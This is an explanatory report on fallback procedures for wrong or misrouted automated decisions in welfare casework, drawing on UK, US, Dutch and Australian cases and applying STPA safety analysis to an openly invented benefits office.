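# Fallback procedures for misrouted and wrong automated decisions in public-sector casework

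## How automated systems sort and decide cases, and how they go wrong

Casework is a public body's handling of individual files, such as benefit claims, tax checks and compliance reviews, from the application or referral that opens a file to the decision and any later review. Many public bodies now use software for part of this work. Some programs decide cases. Others route them, assigning each case to a queue, team, risk group or type of treatment, and leave the decision to staff. Both kinds make mistakes, so an office that relies on them needs a fallback procedure, meaning written steps to follow when an automated result is wrong, doubtful or missing.

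The share of decisions that software makes alone varies a good deal, even within one country. Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, studied four areas of Danish administration. In three of them (illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation), software made 70 to 80 per cent of decisions without a public servant taking part. In the fourth, return to work after long illness, staff handled every case, and the software only compiled data and suggested the next procedural step. Denmark is a front-runner in digital government, and two of the three highly automated systems were still in their introduction phase, so these shares are a poor guide to other countries.

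### One case from arrival to review

A woman who has just claimed Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance if she cannot cover her bills until the first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions paid 1.4 million of these advances to new claimants in 2024–25. Its public record of the software that screens them, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, covers most of the steps in handling a request like hers.

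Once a claim arrives, a common next step is data matching, in which software compares what the applicant has declared with other records and marks any discrepancy. In the newest British example, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) issued its first notice on 26 October 2026 requiring banks to check accounts that receive certain benefits against eligibility indicators, according to IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* Savings above £16,000 normally rule out Universal Credit, but some kinds of capital do not count, so a match proves little by itself. The DWP says in its press release *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* that a flag is not a sign of fraud or wrongdoing.

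When someone requests a Universal Credit advance, the system passes live claim data to a machine-learning model trained on the outcomes of past requests. The model estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to a DWP employee, mixed with a control group of other requests. The employee sees neither the score nor any sign that a model produced the referral, which is meant to keep them from prejudging the case.

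That employee approves or declines the request. The Department for Work and Pensions says that a human makes every payment decision, but in the same record it compares the referred requests with others that are "approved automatically". Both statements can be true only if an automatic approval is not a decision. A fallback procedure has to treat it as one, because an automatic approval can also be wrong and no member of staff has looked at it.

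The applicant then receives a notice of the result. In the Danish systems that Roehl and Crompvoets describe, software also sends this notice, mostly by secure email, and updates the databases in the process, so an error that reaches this stage is already recorded in several places.

If the answer is no, the woman can appeal or ask again. The appeal is the standard one for payment decisions, and she has no separate way to contest the model's referral that led to the refusal.

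### Four kinds of error

"Wrong" covers four different failures here, and they need different repairs.

A case is misrouted when it is in a queue, team or risk group where it does not belong, whether or not a wrong decision follows. The Department for Work and Pensions found signs of this when it assessed the fairness of its advances model in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). Compared with claimants aged 35 to 44, those in some other age groups were more likely to be referred by the model, but their referrals were less likely to be correct. The department accepted that the model was not working as well as expected and promised to retrain it. However, the department counts a referral as correct when an employee goes on to refuse the advance, so a misrouted case is counted as a success if the employee wrongly refuses the advance.

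A wrong outcome is a mistaken decision, whichever queue the case came through. In Michigan, between 2013 and 2015, a system called MiDAS sent automated fraud accusations to tens of thousands of people on unemployment benefit. Newsweek's Suzanne Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that a later state review of 22,000 fraud findings found no fraud in 93 per cent of them. More than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy because they could not pay the debts the system had assigned them, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

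Offices also produce wrong outcomes without software. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives the DWP's estimates for "official error", meaning wrong payments caused by an authority's action, delay or mistaken assessment. In 2025–26 these came to £1.1 billion in overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments. The estimates do not separate software errors from staff errors, so they cannot be used to compare the two.

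An agency can take the right step too late. In *Risky business*, an April 2022 article for the charity Child Poverty Action Group, Owen Stevens describes a claimant whose Universal Credit the DWP suspended because of a doubt about her past right to reside in Britain. The department was right to ask her for information, but it did so six weeks after stopping her money.

The fourth error is failing to act, which is the hardest to notice because nothing happens. Universal Credit claimants write to their case managers through an online journal, and a program scans around two million of these messages a month for signs that someone is at risk of harm. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Urgent Journal Messages*, the program's recall, the share of urgent messages that it flags, was 79.7 per cent in 2024, so it missed about one in five. Case managers still read those messages in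 the ordinary course of work, which limits the damage, but the program is meant to get urgent messages read sooner. The true share of misses may be higher, because the staff whose flags trained the program had flagged only messages containing particular key words, so an urgent message in other words could enter the data as non-urgent.

One case can involve several of these errors. The claimant in Stevens's article answered the late request within days and then asked for updates more than 30 times, but six months after the suspension she had still received no payment.

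### How a wrong queue does harm before any decision

The journal tool far more often makes the opposite error, flagging messages that are not urgent. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are urgent, was 15.3 per cent, so roughly 85 flags in every 100 were false alarms. These harm hardly anyone, because a case manager just opens one message sooner than necessary while another waits a little longer. The same rate in a fraud queue would do more harm, because the harm of misrouting depends on what happens to people while they wait in the queue.

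Delay is the mildest effect. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' own analysis, advance requests that the model refers and an employee then approves take a median of one day longer than those approved automatically. That delay is minor if nearly everyone waits about that long, but the median does not show how long the slowest cases take, and people ask for advances because they are short of money now.

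The burden of being suspected of fraud is harder to measure. A person in a fraud queue may have to produce evidence, attend interviews and explain their household's finances to a stranger, and may never learn why. Stevens writes that 29 constituents of one member of Parliament, all Bulgarian nationals, had their payments suspended with little explanation beyond some suspicion of fraud. The DWP answered that nationality plays no part in its risk scores and that it could not report the nationality of the people affected. If so, it could not have checked whether the suspensions were concentrated in one nationality.

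The worst effect is a stopped payment. By 17 February 2022 the DWP had suspended 174,000 Universal Credit claims after its intelligence unit marked them as a high fraud risk, and it had lifted 5,346 of the suspensions. Most of the claims may have been bogus, since the unit was looking for organised crime, or many genuine claimants may have failed to get through a process they did not understand. *Caught up in the net*, a later Citizens Advice study, cites government data in which one claimant in ten got the benefit back. Citizens Advice advisers reported that these claimants suffered serious financial harm while their payments were stopped, before anyone had ruled on their entitlement.

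### Where such systems are in use in late 2026

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model to pick claims for review. Staff still make every decision, and some of the selection criteria are confidential. Since 2022, DWP agents have rechecked Universal Credit claims for fraud and error under a programme called Targeted Case Review. They had reviewed over a million by spring 2025, according to the department's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). As late as December 2024, the minister Andrew Western (2024) stated in *Universal Credit*, a written answer to Parliament, that algorithmic risk scoring played no part in choosing the claims.

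Confidential criteria may make selection harder for fraudsters to predict, but they also prevent honest claimants from telling whether they were selected by mistake. The reviews themselves had also raised questions of fairness. After interviewing 22 claimants who had been through a review, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) doubted in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* whether the scheme can keep its process fair as it grows.

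The results of the DWP's older advances model give some idea of what to expect. Over three years, it led staff to reject around 7,000 requests and directly saved less than £5 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The department credits its wider controls with preventing much larger losses.

A budget rule is pushing some US states towards automation. States used to pay none of the cost of benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps). Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, most states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of it. Florida's rate is 12.97 per cent, which could cost it $1 billion, according to WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026). Its legislature set aside $4 million for machine learning and gave officials until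 1 September to find a vendor. Nevada has spent about $1 million on a system that gives potential errors a risk score, and West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product.

Michigan's tool checks cases before approval. In three months it checked 17,500 cases and caught more than $150,000 in potential errors. Michigan Public attributes that sum to about 1,500 of the checks, while Blake attributes it to all 17,500. The state has not disclosed a more important number, how often the tool flags correct cases.

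All these states except Florida, whose plans are less far along, have said that caseworkers keep the final say. The incentive is still a concern because a state could lower its error rate while wrongly turning away eligible families. The rate that triggers the penalty includes overpayments and underpayments but, as a finance writer quoted by Blake points out, leaves out eligible people who are wrongly turned away.

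Software can also sort cases to help claimants. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* describes a model that the DWP uses to spot child maintenance arrangements that may be about to break down. The DWP estimates that intervening early keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears. The main concern with this model is that it will miss families who need help.

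### An invented benefits office

Few public bodies publish enough to show how misrouting spreads across their queues, so the worked example from here on is an invented office with made-up figures. It receives 10,000 applications a month, and a program called the router sends each one to automatic approval, a caseworker or investigation.

| Queue | Applications a month | Misrouted | Share of the queue |
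|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 6,000 | 40 | 0.7% |
| Caseworkers | 3,000 | 60 | 2% |
| Investigation | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| All queues | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |

The router sends 97% of applications to the right queue, but a manager who looks only at that figure could miss that one in five applications in the investigation queue does not belong there. That queue handles a tenth of all applications but receives two thirds of the misrouted ones, and it is where applicants can be harmed most before a decision.

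A case is "misrouted" here if the facts available at the time called for a different queue under the office's own rules. The other 800 cases under investigation were routed correctly, but many will have a real discrepancy with an innocent explanation rather than fraud. The 40 in automatic approval pose a different problem because no caseworker sees them, and an applicant who receives too much, or slightly too little, may not notice the error.

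A complete fallback for this office has five parts, listed in the order a misrouted applicant and then the office will need them.

1. A safe default, meaning the state in which the office holds a person's payment or status while it checks a doubtful case. It has to work when the automated result is missing, too. After a cyber attack disrupted DWP online services in November 2026, regular payments continued and the department promised not to sanction people who could not update their details, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.
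2. An escalation route: the named sequence of people or units to whom a disputed case passes, with time limits and powers. Someone on it must be able to move the case to the right queue and to make an override, a human decision that departs from the automated result.
3. An audit trail, the time-stamped record from which that person can reconstruct what happened to the case. The office must start keeping it on arrival, well before anyone knows that it will matter.
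4. A way to find errors that nobody reports, including those among the 40 automatic approvals.
5. A way to pause the router when the errors turn out to have a common cause, followed by remediation, which means finding everyone affected and restoring what they lost.

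## Writing down safety conditions and assumptions in a process model

An office cannot design any of these five parts until it knows which assumptions its software depends on. Safety engineers working on aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants developed a method for writing down such assumptions, and researchers at Delft University of Technology have begun to apply it to public administration.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

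In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents often happen when a controller's model of a process does not match the process. A controller is the person or program that steers the process, and its model is the information it holds about the current state and how that state can change. In one of her examples, the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* thought the doors to the car deck were shut and left the mooring with them open. In another, software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander processed sensor noise as a sign of touchdown and shut down the descent engines too early.

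Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, which nobody can judge by inspecting one component. A thermostat, for example, needs only a simple model: the current temperature, the target and a rule for switching on the heating. If someone stands a lamp next to the sensor, the house goes cold although every part works. Similarly, a router could apply its rules to 10,000 applications without malfunctioning and still harm people if the rules rest on a false assumption about how applicants live.

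A process model can be wrong from the start. It can also become wrong because feedback is missing, false or late, because the controller mishandles correct feedback, or because the system's surroundings change. The engineers who first analysed the safety of pacemakers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Their analysis no longer held once doctors began to use pacemakers in children. Leveson concludes that designers must keep their assumptions "recorded and retrievable", so that anyone who changes the use of a system can find out what its safety depended on.

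### Four conditions and four control errors

Control theory, the engineering discipline behind Leveson's work, sets four conditions for controlling anything. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, restates them for software that makes or informs decisions about people:

- **Goal.** The controller has objectives to meet and safety constraints to enforce. A safety constraint is a rule the whole system must never break, such as "no payment stops on a data match alone".
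- **Action.** The controller can change the state of the process.
- **Observability.** The controller can find out what that state is, through feedback, observation or measurement.
- **Model.** The controller is, or contains, a model of the process. A human controller also needs a model of how the software behaves.

When the model does not match the process, four kinds of control error can follow: the controller takes an unsafe action, fails to take a necessary one, acts at the wrong time, or continues an action for too long or stops it too soon. Casework offices easily overlook errors of duration because the file records a suspension as one event with one date, even though it affects the person every day until someone lifts it. The claimant in Stevens's article, whose suspension lasted for months, suffered from this error as well as from the late request.

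The phrase "process model" has three meanings. Leveson uses it for the controller's internal picture of the process. Dobbe uses it for the whole written description, including all four conditions, although Nouws and Dobbe (2024), in *The Rule of Law for Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration*, return to Leveson's narrower use. Most people in a benefits office would think of a workflow diagram. From here on, "process model" means the whole description, and "internal picture" means one controller's understanding of the process. A workflow diagram is useful for showing that applications pass from the router to an investigator, but it can't show what the investigator believes about them or what evidence would prove that belief wrong.

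### The four conditions in the invented office

The fictional benefits office has several controllers. The router directs each application on arrival, investigators handle the cases in their queue, and a manager runs the whole operation. Each controller needs a description, starting with the router.

Suppose an office's supplier wrote the goal as "send each application to the right queue". That goal has no safety constraints, so the office adds three: no payment stops on a data match alone, no application stays in investigation for more than 10 working days without a written reason, and silence never counts as agreement. Constraints like these cost money and will let some wrong payments through, so senior officials should choose them openly and not leave them to a programmer. Nouws and Dobbe accept that designing for safety involves trade-offs and political choices of this kind.

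The action condition reveals a gap, because the router can place an application in any of three queues but only on the day it arrives. If a payslip that explains everything comes in three days later, the router cannot move the case. Unless the office authorises someone to move cases, the 200 misrouted applications in investigation will stay there until they are decided.

Observability is worse. The router receives the application form and the matched records, and nothing afterwards. When an investigator finds an innocent explanation, the result goes into the case file but never reaches the people who maintain the router. The manager sees only the overall accuracy figure. Leveson cites the basic systems theory principle that no control system performs better than its measuring channel.

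The last element is the process model, the internal picture on which each decision is based. The router's model consists of its rules, one of which treats a gap between declared and recorded income as a sign of concealment. The investigators' model includes the assumption that a case has reached them for a good reason, which is false for one case in five.

Once the office has written this down, it can list the router's possible control errors. The router could send an honest applicant with irregular pay to investigation, which is an unsafe action. It could send an application to automatic approval when a caseworker should have read it, which is a missing action. It could run the data match before an employer's latest figures arrive. Because it never revisits a case, it could also leave someone under investigation long after the discrepancy has gone. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA),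 Leveson's four-step method for finding unsafe control actions and their causes, builds on a list like this.

### Assumptions, checks and owners

Writing down an assumption protects people only if someone tests it. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) asks designers to record how and when someone will check each assumption, and what that person will do if it fails. She wants them to choose assumptions by whether each could plausibly fail during the system's life, not by how probable the failure is, because people estimate such probabilities badly, particularly when a low number is convenient. Leveson names Chernobyl and the space shuttle *Challenger* among the systems that had accidents after analysts put the odds at one in a billion or less.

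The invented office might start with seven assumptions. The numbers are as fictional as the office.

| Assumption | Check | Trigger | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income records show when people earned the money | Compare 50 matched cases a month with payslips | 3 or more differ | Head of data matching |
| People receive and understand requests for evidence | Telephone 30 people a month who did not reply | 3 or more did not receive or understand the letter | Head of correspondence |
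| Every unit reads a marker on a case in the same way | Each quarter, ask ten staff in every unit what each marker means | One wrong answer about a marker that affects money | Records manager |
| An investigation ends when the doubt ends | Each week, list all cases older than 10 working days | Any case without a written reason to continue | Head of investigations |
| Investigators send misrouted cases back | Count the transfers each month | Fewer than 100 | Casework manager |
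| Hardly any automatic approvals belong in another queue | Each month, re-sort 300 of them by hand | 6 or more misrouted | Internal auditor |
| The router's rules match current law, forms and data | Review the rules before any of these change | Any planned change | Legal adviser |

In a real office the last column would hold a person's name and a deputy's, since a post can stay vacant for months. Each row also needs an action agreed in advance because, according to Leveson, people who have to invent a response after bad news arrives tend to start by denying the news. She adds that checks may have to go to an independent body, because project managers are under pressure to deliver. The internal auditor and the legal adviser therefore own the last two rows, rather than the router's project team.

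At the present rate of 40 misrouted applications in 6,000, the auditor's sample of 300 will contain about two, and chance alone will produce six or more, and so a false alarm, in roughly one month out of sixty. If the misrouting rate trebled, however, the check would still miss it in more than four months out of ten. A lower trigger would catch more real increases but raise more false alarms, while a larger sample would catch more but require more checking. The owner should write down why the office settled on its number.

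Owners should not be able to relax a trigger on their own. Before the 1984 gas disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, operators turned off a refrigeration unit, probably to save money. They then raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, which removed the early warning. A benefits office would do the equivalent if it responded to a backlog in investigations by redefining "late" as 30 working days instead of 10.

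A list like this can grow too long for anyone to read. NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month on its shuttle programme before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, but according to Leveson, none of them helped to predict the accident. A later analysis of the shuttle's new safety organisation identified 250 risks, most of which needed no continual monitoring. When researchers used a related method at a drinking-water plant, they identified 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the operators, and the plant adopted 14. These results suggest that the work is manageable, but they come from engineering, where sensors can measure most of what matters, while a benefits office has to telephone people for information.

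Who writes the list matters as much as its length. A salaried official may not think to list "income arrives evenly" as an assumption, because their own income does. Dobbe warns that any formal model imposes somebody's view of the world on others, and he wants the people a system could harm to help design it. For a benefits office, that means involving claimants and the caseworkers who speak to them.

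### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud over childcare benefits. Many fell into debt and had to sell homes or cars, and Dobbe also reports forced divorces and suicides. The tax administration, which paid the benefit, used algorithms that discriminated by ethnicity and income. Dobbe calls the case an example of "the sheer lack of a process model". The system used illegitimate inputs, did not account for how a false accusation affects a household, and its goals included no safeguards.

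In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe (2025) used STPA to re-examine the tax administration's core processes. They found three mechanisms that safety engineers already knew from other industries.

One was a lack of coordination. Several divisions could enter and change risk signals in a central database, and each followed its own standards. Caseworkers could not tell who had registered a signal, changed it or acted on it, and the quality of the data declined as the divisions' practices diverged. Shared control is a familiar source of accidents. Leveson cites a study of the steel industry in which 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where units worked on the same thing, although these areas were a small part of the total. The invented office's list needs an eighth row to cover this, stating that only one unit can change a given marker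 and that every change is recorded with a name.

Another mechanism was a runaway feedback loop around the *toezichtslijst*, a watch list of people whom the administration suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Risk models flagged any signal about a person on the list and passed it to a caseworker for a manual check. Until 2019, the administration also used data from the list to train and test these models.

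A hypothetical example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose 2,000 families are on a watch list and 2,000 are not, and 5 per cent of each group make an innocent mistake on a form. Officials check every listed family and one in twenty of the others, so they find 100 mistakes in the listed group and 5 in the unlisted group. A model trained on mistakes found per family would rate listed families as twenty times riskier, although both groups make mistakes at the same rate. Officials who relied on its scores would then check the same families even more.

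People stayed on the Dutch list for an average of 4.8 years, according to a 2021 study by the consultancy PwC, cited by Enbergs and colleagues. Of the four control errors, this is an action that went on for too long. If each entry had had an end date, and any extension had required a written reason, someone would have had to review the case.

The remaining mechanism was a misunderstood tick-box. By default, the administration ticked a box labelled "1x1" on the cases of people who had unknowingly filed a faulty return, before anyone had assessed those cases by hand. The tick meant that a case needed further assessment, but staff at the national debt collection centre had been given the wrong explanation and believed it meant proven fraud, which removed a person's right to a payment plan suited to their means. As a result, people whom nobody had found guilty of anything lost payment plans that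 might have kept them solvent.

This misreading is the best argument for a written list of assumptions, because a few telephone calls between two offices would have exposed it. The watch list supports the argument less well. Somebody decided to train the models on it, so the loop was partly a design choice, and a person who approves of a choice may not write it down as a risk. Enbergs and colleagues also knew which disaster they were explaining and drew on facts that earlier investigators had uncovered. Their analysis shows that the framework can organise those facts, but not that officials using it in advance would have found them.

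### Robodebt and the even fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clearer test, because its central assumption can be written as one line of arithmetic. The scheme, officially the Online Compliance Intervention, began as a pilot in 2015 and looked for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. It then compared each averaged amount with what the person had reported for that fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that the report was right, and demanded repayment if they did not.

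Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in a year by working 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. In the other 13 fortnights, they have no work, claim benefit and correctly report no income.

| | True earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight | Apparent undeclared income per fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | none |
| 13 fortnights without work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
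| Whole year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 | A$13,000 |

The tax record and every report are accurate, but all 13 nil reports look false. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, a simplified rate, the department would claim back A$500 for each of those 13 fortnights, a total of A$6,500 that the person never owed. Over the year, the overestimates and underestimates are equal in total, but they do not cancel out for the claimant because the scheme acted only on fortnights in which the average exceeded the report. The method is certain to avoid a false discrepancy for a truthful claimant only if their pay is the same every fortnight.

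It is well known that benefit claimants' pay varies. Austaxpolicy's account of an expert report for the later royal commission mentions students in particular, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The report's author, Peter Whiteford, had warned of the problem in 2017. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he thought at the time that the government could not possibly have used income averaging.

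Moynihan, in *Robodebt* (2025), finds that the department also wrongly assumed that silence meant agreement, which made the averaging far more harmful. It sent letters to whatever address it had on file, with no telephone number and no mention of the period in question. People who went online found a long legal text with a "Next" button at the bottom. Many clicked it to find out how to object, but doing so meant admitting the overpayment and accepting a repayment plan.

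Compliance officers reported problems to the department in early 2016, and that December the Australian Council of Social Service asked the government to suspend the scheme. But managers measured success by gross savings, which rose with every false debt. The department paused the scheme in January 2017. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found the scheme consistent with the law, and the department resumed it. It ran until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging were unlawful. Nearly 381,000 people received compensation or had their debts reduced to zero.

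### Whether a written model would have stopped them

Many Australians would say that Robodebt had little to do with missing documentation. Officials knew about the averaging, and some of them hid it. The Department of Social Services had held legal advice since 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official intentionally misled colleagues in the department in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. In such an office, a form with a box for "assumptions" would have contained a false entry. The same objection can be made about the Dutch scandal, since Dobbe himself places the algorithm within a wider policy that dehumanised thousands of families.

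Dobbe replies that in the Dutch case the model should have included the effect of a wrong fraud label on a family's finances and health. Designers would then have had to state safety constraints against unjustified accusations, including a proper way to contest them. The same argument applies to Robodebt. If someone had written the constraint "no debt without evidence of earnings in the fortnight concerned", checking the observability condition would have revealed a conflict, because the scheme worked from annual totals and had no such evidence. A reader would not have needed legal training to see this.

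How much this would have helped depends on how much of the failure came from ignorance and how much from deceit. The commission found both. It blamed the compliance branch's "profound ignorance of social security law", an unrealistic timetable and dishonesty. It cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to a cabinet committee and later became prime minister. The proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission, and ministers worked mainly from summaries. Stating the averaging assumption plainly in the proposal's summary could have changed the discussion, if the people who wrote it had been honest.

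The law alone is not a sufficient safeguard either. Nouws and Dobbe describe a Dutch scheme that used an algorithm to select students for checks on whether they really lived away from their parents. Students accused of fraud could go to court, and in the cases lawyers examined, the courts annulled most of the accusations. Each ruling corrected one case but did not change the selection method. Lawyers and journalists, not the agency, eventually noticed how many of the accused had a migrant background.

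Dobbe's reply covers only half of the problem. A stated constraint would probably have exposed the averaging, but lawyers, staff and charities exposed it anyway between 2014 and 2016, and the scheme still ran until 2019. The scheme also needed someone outside the project who had to see the assumption and could block approval. The National Anti-Corruption Commission considers it very likely that competent independent legal advice would have prevented the scheme from being approved without a change in the law, and perhaps from being approved at all.

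The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had already recommended something close to a process model for budget proposals of this kind. It said departments should state whether a proposal needs new law, attach the legal advice, document the basis for their assumptions, and give that documentation to the finance department to test the assumptions. By February 2026 the government had reported implementing all of these except the last, which is not in the list that the anti-corruption commission published.

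In the invented office, the auditor and the legal adviser should therefore send their results to someone who can stop the router and whose budget does not depend on the router's savings.

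## Turning the model into written fallback requirements

An office needs someone who can stop the router and staff who know what to do with each case it gets wrong. A list of assumptions may include a warning that payslips can contradict income records, but it does not specify who then moves the application or by when. The office can turn such warnings into instructions with STPA, Leveson's method for finding unsafe control actions. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method's four steps mainly with examples from aviation, but an office can follow them too.

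### The four steps

The analysts begin by identifying losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept. *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* (Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe) lists six for two Dutch social security agencies. These include people missing out on benefits they are entitled to, facing unjustified investigations, and receiving benefits they should not. Reducing one loss can increase another. For example, stricter fraud checks usually put more honest people under investigation. Stakeholders can rank the losses, but STPA does not include a method for doing so.

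The analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. They describe each hazard at the level of the whole system and identify its causes later. For example, "an application sits in a queue whose checks it does not need" is a hazard, and a mistake by the router is a cause. The wait may not harm an applicant with savings, but one who is behind with the rent could lose her home.

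The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. According to Leveson and Thomas, the drawing alone can make flaws obvious, such as a controller that lacks the information to choose its commands, or feedback that goes to someone with no power to act on it. The invented benefits office has both flaws because its router gets no feedback and its investigators cannot move a misrouted case.

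In the third step, the analysts ask when each command in the diagram would be unsafe. The handbook's four categories are the control errors described earlier: a command that is missing, harmful, mistimed or of the wrong duration. Leveson and Thomas call this list "provably complete". *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Dutch welfare system, cites the handbook for a longer list of nine types. Most of the additions only subdivide the four categories, but one, an action "provided to the wrong component", describes misrouting exactly.

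An analyst who uses the shorter list has to enter a misrouted application twice, once as a case investigators received by mistake and once as a case caseworkers should have received but didn't. Recording both errors is useful because an investigator who closes the case as "no fraud" only removes it from the wrong queue, and nobody works on the claim until someone also puts it in the right one.

A complete entry states who acts, the type of error, the action, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. For the invented office, one entry would be, "The router sends an application to investigation when the form already explains the income gap, so the application waits in a queue for checks it does not need." The circumstances are essential because sending applications to investigation is part of the router's job and is unsafe only some of the time. They must be facts about the case. "When the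 router mistakes the applicant for a fraudster" would be a cause, and causes belong to the last step.

That step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could happen or how a correct one could have no effect. For example, the router might ignore the box in which applicants explain irregular pay, or an investigator might correctly transfer the application, but to a queue that nobody has opened since the last reorganisation. Leveson and Thomas warn against only listing causes, because a list hides how they combine. An unread queue does little harm if someone checks for old cases every week, but a great deal if that check covers only the queues staff still use. Because beginners can get stuck at this point, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for scenarios, which also lets a reviewer look for gaps.

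### A welfare rule engine in a Dutch municipality

Avola is a rule engine, a program that applies written legal rules to the facts of a case. Caseworkers in a Dutch municipality use it when deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits. For their study of Avola, de Troya and colleagues recruited eight people: four municipal staff, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the municipality, and two advisers from civil-society organisations.

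The researchers first mapped the system, using the municipality's public register of algorithms and other documents. Six of the participants then added to the map in two three-hour workshops. The researchers merged the six versions and did the rest of the analysis themselves, which produced four loss scenarios. All four are hypothetical, and the study does not show that Avola has caused anyone to lose benefits.

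In one scenario, Avola gives a wrong recommendation because a database holds out-of-date information about an applicant, and the caseworker approves it. The municipality's register presents the caseworker as having the final say. One of the civil-society advisers objected that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and anyone who departs from Avola's recommendation may have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check. If so, agreeing is less work than disagreeing. And if those staff check only the departures, nobody reviews the wrong recommendations that caseworkers approve.

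If the applicant complains, the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case, who may have made the mistake. In assessing Avola's impact on fundamental rights, the municipality also noted that error metrics were not tracked. The researchers therefore think staff may settle complaints one by one and never analyse them together. Ten caseworkers could each correct errors caused by the same faulty database without anyone asking the developer to fix the cause.

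The other two scenarios concern outsiders. An ombudsman who wants to know whether Avola's rules match the law will find that the impact assessment mentions pre-launch "legal tests" but does not describe them. A civil-society organisation that wants to go to court needs evidence of errors, which the municipality may not have. The answer to the assessment form's question about the error metrics used to evaluate Avola was that error happens but is "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

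Errors may well be rare, but nobody can know that without counting them. Leveson and Thomas have seen the same thing in engineering, where project teams often dismiss a hazard as "marginal" early on even though it has plausible causes. The researchers attribute the answer to a probable lack of expertise or resources, so it need not be a sign of complacency. They found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and they allow that the company behind it may evaluate it rigorously. But an ombudsman cannot use that evaluation to resolve a complaint if the municipality has not recorded it.

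### Six requirements for the invented office

The analysts turn an unsafe action into a requirement by first reversing it: "The router must not send an application to investigation when the form explains the income gap." The supplier should try to meet this constraint, but cannot promise that the router will interpret every explanation correctly. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to assume that safeguards may fail, and they describe another form of constraint for that case, which fallback requirements also take. It says what must happen to prevent or limit the loss if the hazard occurs. In their aviation example, if two aircraft come too close, the system must detect this and keep them from colliding.

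When an application is misrouted, someone must notice it and move it. The investigator is the first person to read the file, so the office requires the investigator to check, before contacting the applicant, whether the form already explains the gap. The casework manager must own this requirement because the head of investigations has no authority over the queue that receives the case.

STPA shows that a time limit is necessary but not how long it should be. The handbook's examples often leave the number as "TBD" (to be determined). The office chose two working days, which is short enough to spare most applicants a demand for evidence, and then checked that staff could meet that limit. The 200 misrouted applications a month in the investigation queue come to about ten per working day, which is a manageable addition for caseworkers who already handle 3,000 a month.

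The table gives this requirement and five others. Like the office, the numbers are invented.

| Unsafe action | Constraint | Fallback step | Owner | Time limit | Test before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router sends an application to investigation although the form explains the income gap | If the form explains the gap, the application must leave investigation | Investigator transfers it to a caseworker and keeps its original date | Casework manager | 2 working days | Plant 20 such applications; all 20 reach a caseworker in time |
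| Office stops a payment because of a data match | No payment stops on a data match alone | Payment system blocks the stop until a caseworker records other evidence | Head of payments | Immediately | Try to stop 20 test payments on a match alone; all 20 go out |
| Office refuses a claim because a letter went unanswered | Silence never counts as agreement | Staff telephone the applicant, then try another address, before anyone decides | Head of correspondence | 5 working days after the missed deadline | Send 20 test letters to dead addresses; no claim closes |
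| Router approves an application when income data are missing or out of date | No automatic approval without current data | Router sends the application to a caseworker and names the missing item | Head of data matching | Same day | Cut off the income data in a test system; automatic approvals fall to zero |
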